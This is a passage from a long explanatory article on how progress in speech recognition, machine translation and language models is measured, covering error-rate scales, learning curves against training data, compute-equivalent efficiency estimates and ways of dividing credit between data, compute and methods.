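| 2011 to 2017 | 16.1% to 5.1% | 11.0 | 68% | 1.66 |
| 2017 to 2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 0.8 | 16% | 0.25 |

The share of errors removed is the fall divided by the starting error rate. The last column gives the distance on a logarithmic scale, where every halving has the same length:

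halvings = log₂(earlier WER / later WER)

The improvement from 2000 to 2011 was four times as large in points as the one from 2017 to 2021, but the two were almost equal in share of errors removed and on the logarithmic scale. Progress after 2017 was slower than in the 2000s in points per year (0.20 against 0.29), but about two and a half times as fast in halvings of the error rate per year.

A fourth option is to plot accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER. Accuracy rises from 94.9% to 95.7% in the last period, which looks like almost no progress.

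Percentage points are the right unit for someone correcting transcripts, because they give the number of corrections saved per hundred words. Relative scales are better for comparing research progress. IBM's improvements in 2017 removed a similar share of errors from easy and hard calls, while the fall in points varied by a factor of two. Halvings can also be added together, unlike percentage reductions. Two successive 50% reductions count as two halvings, but they remove 75% of the errors, not 100%.

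The relative scales are less reliable at low error rates, where errors in the reference make up much of the score. If errors in the reference accounted for 1.7 points of both the 5.1% and the 4.3%, the true improvement after 2017 was 24%, not 16%.

A BLEU score of 100 means an exact copy of the reference translation, which even an excellent human translator wouldn't produce, so the distance from 100 isn't an error rate and halving it has no clear meaning. Only differences in points are usable, and only between similar systems on the same test.

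### Comparisons that survive

The Switchboard series is still the best long comparison for speech. Some speakers appear in both its training and test data, but results on the CallHome half of the test set can show how much this matters. Cambridge's system had a WER of 25.4% on the whole test set and 19.3% on the Switchboard half. The halves are almost equal in length, so its WER on CallHome must have been about 31%. By 2017, IBM's system had a WER of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, which is 72% lower on Switchboard and 67% lower on CallHome. Hearing the same speakers in training may have helped, but the fall would have been large without it.

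The safest way to compare old and new translation systems is to run them on the same text and have people judge the output, as Graham and colleagues did for the best systems of 2007 and 2012. BLEU is good enough for tracking one family of systems on one test, such as Edinburgh's phrase-based systems from 2013 to 2016.

Small differences at the top of a public ranking are the least reliable, and organisers have begun to respond. Artificial Analysis (2026) published corrected reference transcripts for VoxPopuli and for Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls. The Open ASR Leaderboard now includes recordings that its organisers keep private. Bezzam (2026), in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, counts 11 sets of these recordings from two data companies, covering five accents. Private recordings are harder to train on or tune for, but their scores can extend the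 older series only if someone also runs the older systems on them.

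## How much of the improvement came from more data?

Researchers can measure the effect of training data without comparing scores from different decades. They train the same kind of system several times, on different amounts of data, and score every version on one test. In both speech recognition and machine translation, such experiments have mostly found that each doubling of the data improves the score by a similar number of points. If b is the gain from one doubling, then

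total gain ≈ b × log₂(new amount of data / old amount of data)

If each doubling of the data brings the same gain, eight times the data brings three times the gain of a single doubling. Progress continues under this rule, but each doubling requires as much new data as the system has already used.

### What a doubling costs

Some of the clearest measurements for speech come from Lori Lamel, Jean-Luc Gauvain and Gilles Adda, who trained recognisers for broadcast news in 2000. To avoid paying people to transcribe the training recordings, they used an existing recogniser. They then trained new systems either on all of this material or only on the parts that passed a check against closed captions or other transcripts. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) reproduces their results.

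| Hours, everything kept | Hours, after the check | WER, everything kept | WER, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 26.4% | 25.7% |
| 17 | 13 | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| 28 | 21 | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| 76 | 57 | 22.4% | 21.1% |
| 140 | 108 | 21.0% | 19.9% |

Each doubling lowered the word error rate by about 1.3 points in both versions. At that rate, halving the 21.0% would take eight more doublings, or about 36,000 hours of speech. The first doubling adds 140 hours and the eighth adds 17,920, but each lowers the error rate by the same 1.3 points. If people transcribed the recordings for $100 per hour of speech (an invented price), the first doubling would cost $14,000 and the eighth about $1.8 million.

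Cleaner data could partly substitute for more data. Throwing away about a quarter of the data lowered the error rate from 21.0% to 19.9%, nearly as much as doubling it would have.

### Moore's extrapolation to zero errors

In 2002 the same three researchers published results over a wider range. They compared human transcripts with machine transcripts. For a third series, they cut the text used to train the language model from more than a billion words to 1.8 million.

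| Hours of speech | Human transcripts | Machine transcripts | Machine transcripts, little text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | – | 65.3% |
| 1 | 33.3% | – | – |
| 4 | – | 37.3% | 54.1% |
| 12 | – | 31.7% | 47.7% |
| 27 (human: 33) | 20.7% | 27.9% | 43.7% |
| 53 (human: 67) | 19.1% | 26.0% | 41.4% |
| 135 (human: 123) | 18.0% | 23.4% | 37.4% |

With human transcripts, the gain from each doubling of the data fell from more than 8 points at the start of this range to about 1.4 at the end, so the rule of a constant gain per doubling holds only over a limited part of the curve. The type of transcript also mattered. The 135 hours with machine transcripts helped about as much as roughly 15 hours with human ones, and using human transcripts for all 135 hours improved the result by 14 points.

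Moore fitted straight lines to both sets of results and extended them to an error rate of zero. The lines from 2000 reached zero at 3 to 10 million hours of speech, and those from 2002 at 600,000 to 800,000 hours. Moore estimated very roughly that a ten-year-old has heard 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old 150,000. A recogniser trained on 10,000 hours would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. Moore concluded that collecting more data was not a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that researchers needed methods that would change the slope of the line.

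Extrapolations of such curves also appear in research on AI forecasting. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) includes two charts of error rates against training data that are "extrapolated to perfection".

### What happened at those amounts of data

In 2022, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts from the web, which is inside Moore's lower range. Its error rate was nowhere near zero. Alec Radford and colleagues, who built it, also trained a mid-sized version on smaller samples and averaged its WER over a set of English tests:

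| Hours of training data | Average English WER |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 but lowered the error rate by only one point. Radford and colleagues suggested that the models might be too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from so much data, or that the gains from adding data might be nearing their end. Errors in the reference transcripts would also flatten the curve.

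Whisper is an imperfect test of Moore's forecast because about a third of its data was in other languages or paired with English translations, the web transcripts varied in quality, and its tests included much harder speech than news. But a straight line had to fail eventually, because it predicts error rates below zero. A more plausible rule is that each doubling of the training data removes a fixed share of the errors, so the error rate keeps falling without ever reaching zero. When Radford and colleagues compared languages within Whisper, they found that the WER halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data, or fell by about 16% per doubling.

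Tencent has since exceeded Moore's upper range. Its Hy ASR 3.0 preview, released in August 2026, has an encoder trained on tens of millions of hours of speech, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布语音识别模型Hy ASR 3.0 preview* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model's WER on public test sets was 2.62% for English and 3.34% for Mandarin. But the encoder learned from speech without transcripts, while Moore's lines describe systems that learned from transcripts made by people or machines. Tencent also built the recogniser on a large language model, Hy3, and used several stages of reinforcement learning, so the low error rate can't be credited to more data alone.

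A better way to isolate the effect of data is to compare systems trained on the same amount of it. The Gaussian-mixture system from before 2011 and IBM's 2015 system both learned from about 2,000 hours of transcribed speech, but their error rates on the Switchboard calls were 17.1% and 8.0%. In the broadcast-news experiments, each doubling of the data lowered the error rate by 1.3 points. At that rate, a nine-point reduction from data alone would have taken roughly a hundred times as much speech. The tests differ, so this is only a rough guide, but more transcribed speech can't explain most of the improvement in those years. As Moore had hoped, new methods achieved lower error rates with the same amount of speech.

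### Training on speech without transcripts

Lamel and her colleagues could use untranscribed speech only by having a machine transcribe it first, and the new system then learned from the old one's mistakes. (Whisper's developers tried to remove machine-made transcripts from their data for this reason.) Self-supervised training avoids transcripts altogether at first. A well-known version is wav2vec 2.0, which Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020. It works in four steps:

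1. A network turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds.
2. The training program hides random stretches of the sequence.
3. For each hidden position, the network has to pick the real sound out of a group that also contains sounds from elsewhere in the same recording. To do this well, it must learn which sounds tend to occur together.
4. The developers then train the network on a small amount of transcribed speech, so that it learns which letters go with the sounds it can already tell apart.

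A model trained on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a WER of 4.8% on the easier half of the LibriSpeech test, with the help of a separate language model. Lamel and her colleagues had earlier reached 53.1% on news with ten minutes of transcribed speech. News is harder to transcribe than audiobooks, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

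It is hard to say whether this gain came from data or method. The 53,000 hours of audiobooks were essential, but audiobooks had existed for decades, and a recogniser from 2002 had no comparable way to learn from them.

### Och's 2005 results and the two-trillion-word model

In 2005, Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, gave an invited workshop talk in which he showed translation quality rising with the number of training words. Saphra and colleagues describe the audience as "visibly shaken", with professors worrying about their grant applications and students about their theses. Their account relies on one author's memory. They say the largest system used well over a trillion words, but the figure in Och's slides from a tutorial that September is 219 billion.

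The tutorial, Och (2005), *Statistical Machine Translation*, uses a phrase-based system for Arabic to English. Only the text for its language model changes, from 75 million words to 18 billion in steps of roughly two, and finally to the 219 billion words from the web. Och gives two gains:

- Doubling the news text for the language model adds about 0.5 BLEU.
- Doubling the parallel text (sentences with their translations) adds about 2.5 BLEU.

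Doubling the parallel text therefore raises the score as much as doubling the news text five times, to 32 times the original amount. Doubling both adds 3 points. Och expected that doubling both twice, to 600 million words of parallel text and 150 billion words of news, would raise the score from 53 to 59, not far below the 63 he estimated for human translators. He also warned that on some tests machines had already beaten the estimated human score with translations that were plainly worse than human ones.

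The gain from more news text is about the right size to explain Google's lead in NIST's 2005 evaluation. Going from 75 million to 18 billion words is almost eight doublings, which should add about 4 points, and Google beat the runner-up by 4.7. The comparison is rough because Google's rivals did not all have the same amount of text, but Google could have led by this much without a better translation method.

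Two years later, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described a language model trained on about 2 trillion words, mostly from the general web. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) summarises the 2007 paper's gains as 0.5 BLEU per doubling of news text but only 0.15 per doubling of web text. At those rates, gaining one point takes four times as much news text or about a hundred times as much web text.

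Even this purely data-driven advance needed a new method. The best way of estimating word probabilities at the time was too expensive to run on trillions of words, so Brants and colleagues replaced it with a cruder one that they called Stupid Backoff. To score a word after the four words before it, the program checks whether that five-word sequence occurs in the training text. If it does, the score is

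count of the five-word sequence / count of its first four words

If a word sequence does not appear in the training text, the program drops the earliest word, repeats the calculation with the shorter sequence, and multiplies the result by 0.4. The scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't true probabilities. With little training text, this method worked worse than the standard one, but the difference shrank as the amount of text grew.

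### Learning curves of statistical and neural translation

Neural translation changed how much a system could gain from parallel text. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained phrase-based and neural systems from English to Spanish on 11 amounts of parallel text, from 0.4 million words to 386 million. They also gave a second phrase-based system a language model trained on 2 billion words of Spanish. Slides for Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, reproduce all the scores, of which these are a selection:

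| Parallel text (million words) | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra Spanish | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 11.9 |
| 6.0 | 22.2 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| 12.1 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96.4 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 192.9 | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 385.7 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

When trained on the least data, the neural system produced fluent output that was unrelated to the source. It translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish text about a coordinating body and the announcement of self-determination. It translated the same headline correctly after training on 12 million words.

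The neural system overtook the plain phrase-based one at about 15 million words of translated text. It needed roughly ten times as much to overtake the phrase-based system with extra Spanish text. The neural system could not use the extra Spanish in this experiment, so the second comparison is unfair to it. A developer in 2017 could have found either method better, depending on how much translated text and extra Spanish text they had.

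The neural learning curve is steeper than the plain phrase-based one for only part of the range. Between 0.4 and 24 million words, each doubling of the data added about 4 BLEU to the neural score and 1.4 to the phrase-based score. The final doubling added 0.8 to both.

In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang replied that neural systems did badly with little data because developers used settings meant for large data sets. They trained German–English systems on transcribed talks. With only about 100,000 words of English text, a standard neural system scored zero and a phrase-based system scored 15.9. Sennrich and Zhang modernised the network's design, split words into a smaller set of pieces, updated the weights after smaller batches of examples, and randomly switched off more of the network during training to keep it from memorising the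 sentences. These changes raised the neural score to 16.6.

The neural system thus did better than the phrase-based one with less than a hundredth of the 15 million words that Koehn and Knowles had found necessary. The languages and texts were different, and neither system could use extra text in one language, which had helped the phrase-based system most when parallel text was scarce. Still, Sennrich and Zhang greatly reduced the amount of data the neural system needed to overtake the phrase-based one, and they did so without adding any data. The earlier learning curve had therefore depended on the neural system's settings as well as on the method itself.

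### When more data made translation worse

The rule of constant gains assumes that the new data resembles the old. Koehn and Knowles also trained separate German–English systems on five kinds of text. A neural system trained on 18 million words of legal text scored 31.1 on legal documents. A neural system trained on 14 million words of medical text scored 3.9 on the same documents, while a phrase-based system trained on that medical text scored 10.2. A neural system trained only on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls".

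Training on all five kinds of text together didn't always improve translation. For computer manuals and similar texts, the combined data was more than fifty times as large as the specialised data. Switching to it raised the phrase-based system's score from 39.8 to 44.7 but lowered the neural system's from 42.1 to 35.3.

Dirty data had an even larger effect. Khayrallah and Koehn started with clean German–English text and added an equal amount of raw text from the web:

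| Training data | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 24.0 | 27.2 |
| Clean text plus raw web text | 25.2 | 17.3 |

The phrase-based system gained 1.2 points from the doubling, about what the usual rule would suggest, while the neural system lost 9.9. The most damaging errors were German sentences paired with copies of themselves instead of English translations. Adding enough of these pairs to equal 5% of the clean data cut the neural score to 17.6, presumably because the network learned to copy. The phrase-based system lost only 0.2, since the pairs just add some useless entries to its table. Neural systems therefore made filtering much more important, and a count of training sentences doesn't include that work.

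### Why data and method can't be separated cleanly

The back-translation experiment that Sennrich described shows why it is hard to divide an improvement between data and method. Extra German text raised the neural system's score by 1.0 BLEU point when the English side was left blank, and by 2.9 points when a machine supplied the English. One could credit all 2.9 points to data, since back-translation does nothing without extra German text. One could also credit data with only the 1.0 point gained with the simpler technique, and credit the method with the other 1.9. Both answers are reasonable, and no further experiment would decide between them.

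The same problem affects the whole history of language models. Koehn notes in *20 Years of WMT* (2025) that by 2014, researchers at WMT had an English n-gram model trained on 975 billion words and word pieces from the web. OpenAI's neural model GPT-2, from 2019, was much more capable, but he puts its training data at only 8 billion, so more text can't explain the improvement. GPT-2 could learn from patterns across long passages, while an n-gram model of this kind used only five words at a time. Koehn also counts back-translation among the key ideas that large language models took from translation research. Developers now use it and related techniques to generate training data automatically.

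Sometimes more data made a method unnecessary. Researchers had tried to improve phrase-based translation with a second language model that predicted grammatical categories, such as noun or verb. It helped when training data was limited, but Monz notes that the gains shrank substantially with more data. Similarly, Saphra and colleagues report that Google tested promising grammar-based methods at full scale, yet its last statistical system was still a table of phrases. A method can therefore help a lot in a small experiment but not in a large one, or the reverse, as with neural translation.

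More data also usually means more training compute, so a learning curve measures the effect of both unless the researchers hold compute fixed.

### Languages with little data

Languages with few recordings or translations offer a harder test of how far methods can replace data. In 2023 Saphra and colleagues considered machine translation still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. In the 2025 WMT results, the best system beat the human translation into Bhojpuri but fell well short of the one into Icelandic. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, which has a great deal of text online, so the models probably had more relevant data than the amount of Bhojpuri text suggests.

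Self-supervised training has extended speech recognition to many more languages. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no earlier system had covered. Its encoder learned from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. In 78% of the languages, the largest model got fewer than 10% of characters wrong. Character error rates are usually much lower than word error rates, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. With this training, developers needed much less transcribed speech per language, but they had to use an enormous amount of other speech.

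Large language models can translate some Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, when given a grammar book of the language in their input. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested whether the book's explanations could take the place of examples by giving models the explanations and the translated example sentences separately. Almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. A much smaller translation model, trained further on sentences paired with their translations, did about as well as the language model with the book.

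## How much came from more computation, and how much from better methods?

The training compute of the leading deep learning systems grew about tenfold each year from 2012 to 2019, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). Methods also improved during those years, so better scores could have come from either. In speech recognition, too few developers have published their training compute for anyone to estimate reliably how much each contributed. Translation has a few usable comparisons. Language models have been studied in the most detail, but even those estimates differ widely.

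Researchers have tried three approaches:

- Regression: collect many systems and measure how their scores rise with compute. This assumes that the systems with more compute don't also have better methods, unless the analysis allows for that separately.
- Matching: find how much compute a newer method needs to reach an older system's score. Two systems are enough, but a general conclusion assumes that the answer would be similar at other scores.
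- Retraining: train the old and new methods side by side at several sizes. This assumes that the researchers tuned both equally well. Training old designs at modern scale would also cost a great deal, so researchers usually train small models and assume that the trend continues.

### Translation scores plotted against compute

Thompson and colleagues used regression. They went through 1,058 papers on five tasks, one of which was translation. Few papers reported the number of operations, so for most tasks the researchers estimated it by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. They then fitted the formula

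compute = constant × performance^α

where performance is 1 divided by the error rate. For translation, the "error rate" is in effect the distance from a BLEU score of 100.

For English to French, on the WMT test from 2014, α was around 50. Ten times the compute would then divide the distance from a perfect score by 10^(1/50), or about 1.047. A system with a BLEU score of 40 is 60 points from the maximum, and ten times the compute would reduce that to about 57.3, raising the score to about 42.7. Halving the distance would take 2⁵⁰ times the compute, or about a million billion times. For question answering, α was only 7.7.

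The figure of 50 is very rough. It comes from 13 models, and compute explains only 52% of the variation in their scores. The published statistics imply a 95% interval for α of roughly 30 to 140. The regression also doesn't control for when each system appeared. If later systems had both more compute and better methods, some of the improvement attributed to compute came from the methods, and the true benefit of compute alone was even smaller. For image recognition, Thompson and colleagues included the date and found that three years of better methods helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. They didn't repeat this for translation.

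For English to German, the systems' compute varied too little to give a usable result. The researchers also planned to analyse speech recognition on Switchboard, but too few papers reported compute.

Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress would soon become unaffordable without much more efficient methods. In translation, developers have since used far more compute than went into any system in the study, but mostly to train general language models. Those models also earn money from many other tasks, so revenue from translation alone doesn't have to cover the cost of training.

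### The compute needed to match an older translator

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated how much compute the Transformer needed to match the BLEU scores of two older English–French translation systems.

The first was the 2014 encoder-decoder network that squeezed each sentence into one vector. Training it took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The base-size Transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched the older network about 20% of the way through training. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore

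4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

Google's 2016 recurrent network took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The large Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and caught up after about 68% of its training:

1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

The large Transformer scored 1.9 BLEU points higher than Google's 2016 network while using a sixth of the compute for training, which is good evidence that the method mattered. But compute mattered too, since the large Transformer used seven times as much as the base version and scored 3.7 points higher.

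For several reasons, the two gains can't support the conclusion that translation methods were improving faster and faster, even though the yearly rate is higher for the second. The first gain, 61× over three years, averages 3.9× a year, and the second was 9× in one year.

Both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they aren't independent, and one unusually good design raises both rates. It raises the one-year rate more because that rate is averaged over a shorter period. The one-year rate is also sensitive to rounding the dates. Google published its recurrent network in September 2016 and the Transformer in June 2017, and using nine months instead of a year raises the rate to nearly 19× a year. Dividing 61 by 9 doesn't give the progress between 2014 and 2016, because the two gains refer to different BLEU scores.

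The estimated rate of progress can vary greatly with the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the compute needed to recognize 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) matches newer language models with older ones and also finds a very wide range of rates.

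The result also depends on when the older system's developers stopped training. Hernandez and Brown found in their main study, which was on images, that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also think their approach underestimates progress, because it starts only once some system has reached the target score and leaves out the work that made that score possible. Counting that work for the 2014 translator would mean estimating how much compute an even older method would have needed to match it, if it could have done so at all.

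### What regression shows for language models

Language models have many more public results than translation systems, and the Transformer replaced recurrent networks in both. Developers usually score a language model by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word of a test text, averaged over all the words. A lower loss is better.

Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of a formula to their collection of results. The basic form is

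loss = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Most of the fitted versions left E out, since the data weren't enough to estimate it reliably. The factors q_N and q_D represent better methods and grow by a fixed percentage every year. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from one billion words as an earlier model did from two billion.

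The preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. But no pair of real systems in the data shows a reduction anywhere near 22,000-fold, and that figure also includes the benefit of cleaner training data. The Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

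*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, compares three similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but argues that they measure different things. One comes from Ho and colleagues, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and one is based on the falling price of using models. Their agreement is therefore weak support for any of them.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a more serious problem with the formula from Ho and colleagues, which assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Some laboratories are ahead of others, and a laboratory may choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work.

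This can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate by using more data, data looks less useful than it is, and the regression overestimates progress in methods. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The measured rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

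Whitfill also found a hint about which case applies. Controlled experiments, in which the methods stay the same, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The formula calculates the yearly progress in using data by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make that progress look nine times too fast. Applying the same correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time to more than six years and reduce the 22,000-fold saving to about threefold. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed their low β to the sizes of the models in their data.

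In 2026 Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, replied in Epoch AI's essay that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but Ho still thinks progress is fast. The essay's best guess is a tenfold saving in compute each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. That figure also includes gains from better data and from further training after a model's main run. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From this, Ho estimates a saving of two to five times a year.

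### Retraining the older design

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different laboratories by training the models themselves. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that learns what to keep from earlier words and was the usual choice for language models before the Transformer. They trained both designs on the same web text, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

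They subtracted 1.9 from every loss as the unavoidable part, and then fitted a curve to the best results of each design, with C for the training compute:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, because its exponent is larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reduce the remaining loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. If the exponents had been equal, the two ratios would have been the same.

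According to the curves, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4, so a single number such as the 7.2 from Ho and colleagues can describe the gain at only one scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and added estimates for other improvements:

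| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| All the smaller improvements they counted | 2.6 |
| Together | 3,360 |

The better balance between model size and data comes from 2022 research by the AI company DeepMind, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. This gain also grows with scale. Together, the two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better methods would be about 20-fold. Hardware that doubles in performance every two years, the traditional rate, improves 32-fold over a decade. So a group with a small budget may have gained less from a decade of new methods than from better chips over the same period.

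The smaller improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017. Multiplying the separate effects gave an expected combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but the measured gain was only a factor of 1.33. Combining the gains that many papers claim for their own techniques would therefore exaggerate progress.

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the experimental results. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho objects to extending the results over about five further powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might have helped the LSTM, since few people have tried to train LSTMs at large scale.

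The evidence is mixed on whether the gains from better methods in speech and translation depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, in which Transformer models of speech sounds improved faster with scale than LSTM models did. But they also cite a 2022 translation study by Yamini Bansal and colleagues, in which adding training data improved different designs at much the same rate. The gains of 61 and 9 from Hernandez and Brown can't show whether scale matters, because each compares the Transformer with a different older system.

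A scale-dependent gain also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline model. Some Transformers use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this halves the compute needed at any scale. If each model in a series of these Transformers is trained with more compute than the last, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow, because the gain is always a factor of two.

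Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) disputes the constant factor of 2. It cites two later studies, which estimate factors of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the advantage grows with scale. Forethought also calculates that if nobody had used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised the figures used in this calculation, but it remains true that part of what looks like steady progress from new methods is one older method benefiting from more compute.

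*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence for scale dependence, but suggests that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have worked on methods that do well with little compute. The 13-month figure would then be too pessimistic for a world with fixed compute.

### Why the order of attribution matters

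When the benefit of a method depends on scale, even perfect measurements don't give a single way to divide the credit. Suppose a laboratory tests an old and a new speech recogniser, each with a small and a large amount of compute, and gets these (invented) word error rates:

| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20% | 16% |
| New method | 18% | 8% |

When the field moves from the old method with small compute to the new method with large compute, the WER falls by 12 points, from 20% to 8%. How much of that drop is attributed to each change depends on which is assumed to come first. If the method changes first, it lowers the WER by 2 points, to 18%, and compute lowers it by the other 10. If compute grows first, it lowers the WER by 4 points, to 16%, and the new method lowers it by the other 8.

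The new method alone adds 2 points and more computation alone adds 4. Combining them adds another 6. Each historian credits all 6 of those points to whichever change came last, and neither is mistaken.

Shapley averaging, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, calculates the credit for every possible order and takes the average:

- Method: (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points
- Compute: (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 points

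The shares always add up to the whole improvement, and nobody has to choose whether to count computation or methods first. In this example, the average splits the 6 shared points equally. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. Someone deciding whether to buy more computers or hire more researchers would learn more from the four original numbers.

Ho and colleagues used Shapley averaging to divide the gains predicted by their formula between scale and methods. Across various pairs of language models, they attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to better methods. Between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 Transformer, they attributed only about 21% to methods, although the whole design had changed. One reason is that this version of the formula lets methods improve only gradually with the date, so it can't give extra credit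 to a new design. It also has no term for a method that makes additional compute more useful. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the Transformer, some of the credit given to scale belongs jointly to scale and methods.

The averages can also be strange. In Koehn and Knowles's English–Spanish experiment, switching from phrase-based to neural translation lowered the BLEU score by 14.8 points with the least training text and raised it by 2.5 points with the most. Averaging the two credits the neural method with −6.2 points, even though the best system in the experiment was neural. The average is negative because it includes a neural translator trained on 0.4 million words, which nobody would have used.

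Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published a larger grid of real results in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained language models using seven public recipes (the network's design and training procedure) and seven public collections of text, all dating from 2019 to 2025. For models trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding one number for the recipe to another for the text explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Recipes and text therefore interacted little at this scale, so the order in which gains are credited to them would matter much less than in the invented example.

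At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. Multiplying the two predicts a combined gain of 44, but Patel and Han measured a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. The two improvements were nearly independent in points but overlapped a good deal when converted into compute, so the unit affects the answer as well as the order. Their models were small, and they warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large ones.

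### Methods that had to wait for hardware

The history of speech recognition contains almost no results from large neural networks trained on early computers. Researchers had neural recognisers by about 1990 but couldn't train large ones. According to a paper that Thompson and colleagues quote, deep networks were still "too slow for large-scale applications" in 2009.

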